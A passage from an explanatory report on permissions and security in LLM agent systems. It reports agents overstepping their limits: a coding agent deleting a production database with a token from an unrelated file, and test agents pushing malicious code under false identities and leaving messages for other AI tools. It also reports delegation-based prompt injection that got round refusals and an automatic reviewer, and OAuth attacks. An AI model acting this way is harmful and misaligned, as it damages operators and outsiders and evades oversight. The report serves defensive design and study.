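| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Models that often refused a user became much more compliant when the command came from an agent. Models that already obeyed users had little room to become more compliant, and a few resisted agents slightly more. Across all 18 models, about three quarters of the prompts succeeded when they came from a user and about four fifths when they came from another agent. The gap was much larger for Claude and Llama 4.

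Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, but their design doesn't fully isolate trust. The prompts from users and documents contained aggressive wording, such as orders to ignore prior knowledge or act without confirmation. The calling agent removed this wording and passed on only the command, so the second agent had fewer warning signs. The second agent's instructions also stated that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. A real system would probably have both features, so the result is a useful warning, but trust between agents is only one possible explanation for it.

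A smaller follow-up tested narrower tools on three of the models. When the second agent had only a tool for checking network connections, it extracted the network address from the request and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. When it had a file-search tool that could also run other programs, the attack succeeded on all three models, which showed that narrow permissions protected the system only if the tool itself was limited in what it could do.

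In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a more specific mechanism in coding tools that let an agent launch a sub-agent. The software around the model, called the harness, labels each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give tool output the least authority. But when an agent delegates a task, the harness presents the task to the sub-agent as a user's message, even if the task's content came from a file an attacker wrote.

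In one test, researchers asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server with an obvious back door. When the request came from a file, the agent inspected the server and refused. When the file told the agent to delegate the job, a sub-agent running the same model started the server. The researchers then switched on an automatic reviewer, a second model that examines actions before they run. It classified the action as high-risk but allowed it on the false ground that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

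He and colleagues tried 13 attack goals on six coding tools. They achieved every goal on all six with unrestricted permissions, and every goal under automatic review on the three tools that offered it. Once the attacker's text had been labelled as a user's, the attacks succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time on average, excluding attempts in which the first agent never passed the text on. This relabelling explains why an agent that may not do something can sometimes get it done by launching another agent. It also suggests that the harness should keep the original source attached to text when it delegates a task, a repair that does not depend on the model's judgment.

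Newer models resist some of these attacks better. In simulations of a life-support system, *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) found that GPT-6 almost never began a shutdown when planted text requested one. Grok 4.7 resisted more than its predecessor when the text came through less trusted channels, but it carried out the lethal attack in every trial when the text appeared to come from a trusted source. The source's apparent authority mattered far more than how deadly the request was. The study concludes that designers should use controls outside the model to determine which channels may change a critical duty.

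### Rules on which agent may call which

Agents outside ServiceNow have also used their permissions for callers that nobody had authorised to give them work. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a search agent with no access to a smart lock got the lock's agent to open the front door. The caller can also be a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) carried out most requests from people who did not own them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 email records.

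A company that runs all its own agents can fix this in its settings. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish that situation from shared environments with agreed rules and from the open internet, where no single organisation can control every agent. SAGA, a research system by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, addresses agents that belong to different people. Each user writes a contact policy for each of their agents, listing who may start a conversation with it and how many one-time keys each caller may receive. One of their examples contains these rules:

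| Caller | One-time keys |
|---|---|
| Alice's calendar agent at the company | 15 |
| Any calendar agent at the company | 10 |
| Any agent at the company | 25 |
| Any of Bob's agents at an outside mail provider | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The most specific of them applies, so the agent gets 15 keys. A caller that matches no rule gets no keys and is refused.

A central service called the Provider keeps the register of users and agents and enforces the policies. Suppose agent B wants to contact agent A:

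1. B asks the Provider, which checks A's policy and B's remaining allowance. If both permit the contact, it gives B one of A's one-time keys and reduces the allowance by one.
2. B contacts A directly. Each combines its own secret key with the other's public key to calculate the same shared key, which nobody else can derive.
3. A creates a token containing a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests, and B's public access key. It encrypts the token with the shared key and sends it to B.
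4. B attaches the token to each request. A checks that it issued the token to B, that the token has not expired and that B has not used up the requests.

The Provider does not handle the messages themselves. If B's allowance is *b* keys and each token permits *Q* requests, B can make at most *b* × *Q* requests before A's owner has to renew the allowance. With 15 keys and 20 requests per token, the maximum is 300. Allowing more requests per token means the caller contacts the Provider less often, but a hijacked caller can do more before it needs another key. Syros and colleagues tested the design on meeting scheduling, expense reports and collaborative writing, and report minimal delay and no loss in task performance. They assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may observe who contacts whom.

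A contact policy like this would have stopped Costello's attack if the Record Management agent's policy had left out the summarising agent. But if the summarising agent needed to save its summaries through the Record Management agent, the policy would have had to include it. The token would then have been valid, because it identifies the caller and limits the number of requests but does not specify which ticket the caller may read or change.

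## Two incidents of over-broad access without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that provides software car rental businesses rely on. Three months later, agents in a British government test took action against people and organisations unconnected to the test. In both cases the agents were trying to finish tasks their operators had set, and they had access that nobody meant them to use that way. No outsider had planted text or stolen a password.

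### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder described what followed in a public post. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token for Railway's programming interface (API) in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send one request to delete a volume that held the production database.

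The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The two accounts agree about the request but differ on the backups.

| Point | PocketOS's founder | Railway |
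|---|---|---|
| The task | Routine work in staging, interrupted by a credential mismatch | Nobody told the agent to delete a database; it treated deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated |
| The token | In an unrelated file, with a reach the founder had not suspected | A long-lived token on the user's machine, with access to the whole account |
| The deletion | One call removed the production volume | Confirmed: one authenticated call, which the API carried out immediately |
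| The backups | Stored in the same volume and lost with it | The call made them look unavailable, but Railway also kept copies offsite |

Railway could check the request against its own records, but it presumably relied on the founder's account of what the agent had been doing beforehand, since that happened on PocketOS's side.

The accounts of the backups differ less than they seem to. The call deleted the volume and everything attached to it, so the customer saw no backups, and Railway at first indicated that it could not recover any. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the founder's message of 27 April reporting the recovery. Railway keeps offsite copies for hardware failures and natural disasters. A backup offers no protection against a call that can also delete it, and these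 copies were useful here because the token gave no access to them.

A Railway account token works for everything in the account, across every workspace the user belongs to. A workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Third-party applications can instead ask a user for particular permissions through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. PocketOS's token was an account token. In an access matrix based on the agent's task, the agent's row would have listed only staging. Its actual authority was much larger because it could use any credential in any file it could read.

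### Who was responsible

The founder complained that PocketOS had no way of guessing how much the token permitted. Railway replied that its API had treated the request like any other from a deployment script, and that a narrower token had been available. But Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Some readers of Tom's Hardware blamed PocketOS for letting an agent delete a volume, but the company doesn't seem to have decided to allow that when it let an agent read its files, one of which contained a token.

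PocketOS bears some responsibility because it could have kept the token away from the agent. Railway's share seems larger, because it had already put a 48-hour delay on deletions in its dashboard but not in its API, and it could fix this for every customer at once. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part.

Removing any one of these permissions would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

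- **Reading the file with the token.** The agent would have needed another credential to reach the production volume.
- **Using the token outside staging.** Railway would have refused the request, because the volume belonged to production.
- **Deleting volumes.** A token for routine deployment can usually do without this operation.
- **Deleting immediately.** PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion.
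- **Deleting backups along with the volume.** The service would still have gone down, but PocketOS could have started restoring it without waiting for Railway to find other copies.

Railway has changed the last two. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, and so does the deletion of the backups. It is still reviewing how it presents token scopes. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and asks the user which projects an agent may access. This feature already existed and would have made no difference while the old token remained on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. A fixed set of tools rules out operations that no tool offers, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

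### Blast radius and reversible operations

Engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage a component could do with the authority it holds. It is useful as a design quantity because a designer can estimate it before anything goes wrong, without predicting what the model will do. Let S(c) be the set of all sequences of operations that component c could carry out, using every permission and credential within its reach. Let L(s) be the loss that remains after the owner has recovered what can be recovered from sequence s. The blast radius is then

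B(c) = max L(s), over all s in S(c).

The formula gives two ways to reduce the number. A narrower token removes sequences from S(c). Delaying deletion, or keeping a copy that the agent cannot change or delete, leaves the sequences possible but lowers the loss from each. PocketOS had neither kind of limit on the deletion call, and its worst case depended on copies it didn't know about.

A better-behaved model is less likely to cause damage, but its behaviour doesn't reduce how much damage its access allows. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model cards, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production. Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2 per cent and the later Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8 per cent. Even at 0.8 per cent, an agent that met 100 independent situations like those in the test would have a 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈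 55 per cent chance of failing at least once. Ordinary work presumably presents fewer such situations than a test designed around them, but a busy company's agents may run thousands of tasks a week.

With delayed deletion, the service marks the volume as deleted but schedules the actual removal for later, and the owner can cancel until then. Abdelwahab sums up the policy as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway also lets users collect a set of changes, inspect the differences and then apply or discard them. Like approval prompts, this requires a person's attention before every change. Delayed deletion requires much less attention during routine work because a person has to step in only after something has gone wrong.

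The delay protects the data only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, which is likely when a business stops working but less likely when an archive disappears. The token that requests the deletion must also be unable to shorten the delay or purge the copies. A delay on deleting volumes does not protect against an agent that overwrites the data inside one, which is how Tymshare's compiler destroyed the billing file, so the owner also needs earlier versions. Holding deleted data also takes up storage and is a problem for anyone who deleted a file because it should never have been there.

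Many harmful operations can't be undone. An agent can't take back a customer list it has sent to a stranger or a deceptive message it has sent to a person. The designer has to prevent such operations by withholding the permission to send or by holding the message before it leaves.

### Open internet access in a cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what the most capable AI models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. An agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

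| Model | Runs | Runs with actions out of scope | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Agents also contacted other people directly and left text meant to mislead other AI tools. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. A human reviewer caught the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance, not a technical safeguard, prevented it.

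AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and none of them broke out of its enclosure. The access was meant partly to let them download tools and partly to make the test match what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents were meant only to attack the simulated network and fetch what they needed for that, but their network permission let them exchange data with any public site.

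Like the Tymshare compiler's licence, the open connection was ambient authority. An agent could use it to message a stranger as easily as to fetch a tool. It also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Isolating the virtual machines from one another could not prevent this, because each could reach the same public website.

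AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with this error. An impossible task probably encourages such behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain it, because agents in other runs exceeded their scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

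### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

Both AISI and Anthropic published analyses of the model's behaviour in October. AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined why the model had treated a real maintainer as a simulated character. When an agent's context fills up, the software summarises its earlier work. The researchers took the run to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The model then carried on, with a simulator in place of the internet.

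With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. Yet after about four, it was already more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The researchers then added a section stating that it must not attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition reduced attacks from 100 per cent to 12 per cent. Operators would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better than in a summary. But an enforcement point that let through 12 per cent of the requests it should refuse would be unacceptable.

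Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. When a model stopped without trying, they read its reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
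| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The right-hand column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, such as a site it could not register with. Its score might rise if it had broader access or more skill. This is encouraging for access designers in one respect, because ordinary obstacles stopped agents that had no other reason to stop.

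The simulation complicates the comparison. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models more often recognised that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended). According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may explain part of their improvement, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

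Someone can decide how much network access to give without settling this question. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls for test environments that prevent AI systems from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

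### Narrowing the network

AISI could have removed several permissions separately:

- **Connecting to arbitrary sites.** A short list of approved sources, or copies of the tools inside the range, would have prevented nearly all of the actions against outsiders.
- **Creating accounts, posting and uploading.** Agents could have searched and downloaded but not put code in front of a maintainer. The filter would need care, because even a request for a page can carry data in its address.
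- **Sending messages to people.** This would have stopped the direct approaches, though not the submission of code.
- **Using anonymising networks.** The agent used one, Tor, to get round some of the code-hosting site's restrictions. Blocking it would have made the main attack harder without making it impossible.
- **Reading what other runs had published.** Later agents could not have picked up the accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left.

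The list of approved sources is the strongest of these measures, but it also has the biggest drawback. A human attacker can search the whole internet, so a test that limits a model to the list may underestimate what the model could do. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

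Agents were acting outside their scope from 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July, when it detected traffic going through Tor. AISI stopped all runs within an hour. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter internet controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and a review of how it designs tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

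### How common such incidents are

AISI's count of 10 runs out of 122 comes from hard tasks with safeguards off, and 9 of the 10 involved one model. It is weak evidence about agents doing office work.

Anthropic has searched a far larger collection of records, drawn from its own tests and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. AISI had chosen to grant the access that its agents misused, whereas the operators here believed that the models had no internet access and so could not consider whether that access was too broad.

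Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber test, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

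Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is to review AISI's incident, and Anthropic has also assembled transcripts to share with METR.

Like AgentDojo's attack success rate, these figures cover only what agents did, so they leave out excess access that no agent has used yet. PocketOS's token could already delete the production database on 23 April, but an incident count taken that day would have missed it. An audit could have found it by listing each credential an agent can read, the operations that credential permits and which of them the agent's work has ever required.

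## OAuth tokens for AI agents and tool servers

The PocketOS agent could delete a production database because it found a token that worked across a whole hosting account. The usual way to give a program narrower access is OAuth, a family of internet standards that lets a user grant limited use of an online account without sharing the password. Agents now use OAuth to reach tool servers, and tool servers use it to reach the services behind them.

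### What a token permits

OAuth has four parties. In the example of the assistant that prepares a sales summary, the analyst is the resource owner, the software that runs the orchestrator is the client, and the record store is the resource server. The fourth is an authorization server, which issues the tokens. The company's login provider might run it.

When the client needs access, it sends the analyst's browser to the authorization server. The analyst logs in there, sees which program is asking and what it wants, and approves or refuses. After approval, the client receives an access token and attaches it to every request. The token has three main limits:

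- **Scope** is the set of operations and resources that the token covers, written as short strings such as `sales:read`.
- **Audience** is the service that the token is meant for. The mail service should refuse a token meant for the record store.
- **Expiry** is the time after which the token stops working.

Let need(r) be the scopes that request r requires. A server s that receives the request at time t with token T should accept it only if

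aud(T) = s, t < exp(T) and need(r) ⊆ scope(T).

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without server-side authorization logic as a common mistake. For example, if the analyst may see only one region's sales, the server should not return other regions' sales just because the token has the `sales:read` scope.

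Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A short expiry limits the harm from a stolen one. However, clients often hold a refresh token too, a longer-lived credential that they can trade for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief with a working refresh token can keep renewing access until someone revokes the token.

### One request under the current MCP specification

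The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization requirements for remote servers. The revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) described as current in September, treats a protected tool server as an OAuth resource server. Suppose the record store is such a server and the orchestrator wants the quarter's sales. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the following exchange:

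1. The client sends its request without a token. The record store refuses, and its reply gives the scope required, here `sales:read`, and the address of a document about the server.
2. The client reads the document to find the authorization server, and records that server's identity.
3. The client needs an identifier of its own. It can use one that the operators arranged beforehand, or the web address of a document that describes it. It can also register on the spot, which the revision deprecates but still allows.
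4. The client creates a random secret and opens the analyst's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret, the scope and the record store's address.
5. The analyst approves, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code.
6. The client checks any server identity in the reply against the one it recorded, then trades the code and the original secret for an access token. Somebody who intercepted the code would not have the secret. This protection is called PKCE.
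7. The client repeats its request with the token. The record store checks the token, including its audience, and returns the sales figures.

The client can hold the token outside the model's context, which keeps credentials separate from data as KeyKOS did.

If the orchestrator later tries to change a record, the server refuses again and names the missing scope, `sales:write`. The client should then request the union of the scopes it has already requested and the new one. With S₀ as the first set and Rᵢ as the scopes that the i-th refusal names, the client ends up asking for

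Sₖ = S₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ.

The rule keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs, and the server doesn't have to track each client's permissions. But the set of requested permissions never shrinks, so an attacker who hijacks the orchestrator late in a long task may get every permission the orchestrator has needed so far. The user or the authorization server can refuse part of a request, and a client could discard its token between tasks.

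The first request can also be too broad. If the server's refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, this list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but *Security Best Practices* describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a server does this, a client that follows the specification could request administrator access to read one file.

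Authorization is still optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should get credentials from their environment instead of through MCP's authorization process. These credentials carry whatever permissions their issuer granted, and MCP does not narrow those permissions to fit the task.

### The service behind the tool server

A tool server often calls another company's service to do the work. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to that service and requires it to use a separate token from the service's authorization server. Forwarding would let one stolen token work in several places, and the other service could log requests under the wrong party.

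*Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack that doesn't require a language model. A tool server uses one fixed identifier at an outside service for all its clients. When a user approves the connection, the outside service stores a cookie recording that consent. An attacker then registers a new client with the tool server, with a callback address the attacker controls, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service recognises the cookie and skips the consent page. The tool server then sends its authorization code to the attacker, who trades it for a token and reaches the user's account. To prevent this, the tool server must record which clients each user has approved and ask the user about any new one before contacting the outside service.

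How the server obtains its second token is less settled. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) noted in January that MCP left this mechanism to implementers. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed to an open request for MCP to support token exchange and called every company's current integration improvised. The July revision does not list token exchange among its underlying standards, although MCP also has optional extensions.

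### Token exchange and the record of a chain

In token exchange, a service trades a token it has received for one that works at the next service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose the orchestrator calls a forecasting service, which needs figures from the record store. The forecasting service sends the authorization server the token it received, called the subject token, and a token identifying itself, called the actor token. It also names the record store as its target. The new token might contain these fields:

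```
{
  "sub": "analyst@example.com",
  "aud": "https://records.example.com",
  "scope": "sales:read",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://forecast.example.com",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://orchestrator.example.com"
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the analyst, on whose behalf the request is made. The outer `act` field identifies the service now acting, and the `act` field nested inside it identifies the service that acted before. Jones and colleagues call this delegation because the forecasting service keeps its own identity while representing the analyst.

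The alternative is impersonation, in which the forecasting service submits only the analyst's token and the new token has no `act` field. The record store cannot distinguish the service from the analyst, so it logs the service's requests as hers. Impersonation is simpler, and services without support for agents can accept the token. But an investigator who finds a suspicious request can't tell from the token whether the analyst made it.

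A delegation token records that an agent is acting for a user, but it can carry the same scope as a token that doesn't record this. In the ServiceNow attack, a delegation token would have recorded that agents were acting for the administrator, but the check on the protected ticket would still have passed if it considered only the administrator's rights.

Under the standard, a server may base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as "informational only". The record store can therefore refuse the forecasting service, but it cannot use the nested field to refuse every request that passed through an orchestrator known to read strangers' email.

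In Jones and colleagues' example of delegation, the exchange by itself narrows neither the scope nor the lifetime of the access. The subject token and the new token both have the scope `status feed`. The subject token expires at 1441910060, in seconds since the start of 1970, and the new one expires at 1441913610, almost an hour later. Revoking the original token doesn't generally cancel the derived one, whereas switching off one of Miller's forwarders cuts off everyone downstream.

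For each hop i to be a true attenuation, a system would need at least

scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ scopeᵢ and expᵢ₊₁ ≤ expᵢ.

An authorization server may enforce both conditions, and Jones and colleagues mention a narrower token as one possible result, but the standard does not require it. The first condition is also hard to check across services, because each service defines its own scopes. No general rule determines whether `forecast:run` at one service includes `sales:read` at another, so someone has to write down how the scopes correspond. Macaroons let any holder narrow a token without contacting the authorization server, and Bounded Agents computes a narrower limit at each hop.

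A request for several targets can also cover more access than the client needs, because every scope applies to every target. A client that requests three scopes at four services is requesting all 12 combinations, even if it needs only four.

### What a signed agent card establishes

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), launched in April 2025, lets agents find and call one another. An agent publishes a card describing itself and can sign it so that others can detect a forgery. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) explains that a signed card establishes "who a peer claims to be" but does not limit the authority that a calling agent passes to that peer.

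If the orchestrator finds a forecasting agent through A2A, the signature can help it avoid an impostor. The orchestrator still has to decide whether to give the agent one quarter's figures or a token for the whole record store. A valid signature also can't show that the agent will resist planted text. Wei and Xiong cite a research design, cA2A, that adds a record of each hop and credentials whose permissions narrow as agents pass them on. They also note that a restriction can disappear when a detailed policy is translated into a coarser token.

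### What researchers found on live servers

A specification protects only the servers that follow it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and counted the 7,973 that gave a valid reply as live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one mistake.

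Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) exposed their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined more closely seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The 40.55 per cent is therefore a good measure of how often operators omit authentication, but not of how often this exposes something valuable. The search engines also miss servers on private networks.

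The researchers then tested how well OAuth worked in practice. They kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised automatic client registration, because their tools could not automate manual registration. After removing duplicates, broken servers and servers they could not access, they had 119. They observed the traffic between each server and a standard client, altered some requests to see whether the server would accept them, and confirmed every flaw by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data.

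| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 |
| The server accepts requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page does not show where the code will go | 72 |
| The server accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
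| PKCE protects the first connection but not the one to the service behind it | 12 |
| An attacker can alter the return address hidden inside a request | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that ties a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

Every server had at least one flaw. The counts in the table add up to 335, although the paper gives the total as 325.

The most common flaw lets an attacker register a client whose callback address is the attacker's own website. The attacker then sends the victim a link to the real consent page, and if the victim approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client created the secret. Since the attack needs the victim's approval, a consent page that clearly shows where the code will be sent would stop some attempts, but on 72 of the servers the page did not show this.

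All 119 tested servers had flaws, but they make up only about 5 per cent of the 2,428 OAuth servers and are not a random sample, so the finding does not extend to all of them. The researchers selected servers that allow on-the-spot registration, where the most common flaw occurs. Servers that require manual registration could be safer in this respect, and the large companies whose access controls kept the researchers out might be more careful generally. Still, PKCE was missing or weak on 81 of the 119 servers, which is a bad result for a protection that MCP requires.

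The study appeared in May, before the July revision deprecated on-the-spot registration. In August, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported that 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8 per cent, lacked OAuth. That share includes servers protected by fixed tokens or keys, so the comparable figure in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.55 per cent, not 40.55 per cent. Across a pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that required no credential and whose names or descriptions indicated that they run operating-system commands.

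All the flaws in the table concern who can obtain or use a token. A server with none of these flaws could still issue tokens that permit far more than a task needs.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records, and Drift stored OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many companies.

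The intrusion began months earlier. According to The Record, the security firm Mandiant found that someone had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June. The attackers later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered either system, or why the tokens were stored there.

According to Krebs on Security (2025), the theft ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not mention the theft. Google published a warning on 26 August and widened it two days later because the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). It then advised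 customers to treat every token that Drift held as compromised.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers took refresh tokens and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The true total is probably between these figures, because the first includes organisations that may not have been affected and the second excludes any that had not come forward.

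Salesforce's platform had no vulnerability that the attackers needed. They presented valid tokens to the service that the tokens were meant for, so a check on audience would have passed. The other limits could have helped to different degrees:

- **Short expiry** would have made stolen access tokens useless quickly. It would not have stopped an attacker who also had refresh tokens and whatever Drift used to renew them.
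- **Narrower scope** could have reduced what each token exposed. A chat agent that looks up and records sales leads presumably has little need to export a company's data in bulk.
- **Proof of possession** requires whoever presents a token to show that they also hold a secret key. This would have protected the tokens unless the attackers found the keys in the same cloud environment.
- **Limits on volume** at Salesforce might have slowed the copying, since a connection that normally handles individual leads was suddenly exporting large amounts of data.

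The theft was so large because Drift held tokens for all its customers in one store. A breach of that store could expose roughly everything the tokens could reach, but a customer reviewing its own connection would have seen only one token for one application. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst as saying that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to tokens for any organisation linked to Drift.

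The damage could also spread beyond Salesforce, because the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as Amazon's and Snowflake's. Çelebi (2025), in *Salesforce pulls Drift app after OAuth exploitation by hackers*, reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace. Revoking Drift's tokens does not cancel a cloud key that an employee pasted into a support ticket, so affected companies had to search their own records and replace any passwords and keys they found.

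None of the accounts of the theft describes the language model as a cause. Drift's tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if ordinary code had written the chat messages. Companies that connect agents to many services are building similar stores of tokens, which need protection no matter how well the agents behave.

### Proposals and official work

Several groups are trying to make delegation to agents explicit. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a framework for authenticated delegation. According to Zhou and colleagues, it extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with credentials and metadata specific to agents. The aim is a chain of delegation that is limited in scope and auditable. Giving an agent its own credential also lets a service tell it apart from its user, which avoids the main weakness of impersonation. The July revision of MCP does not list the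 framework among its underlying standards, so for tool servers it is still a research proposal.

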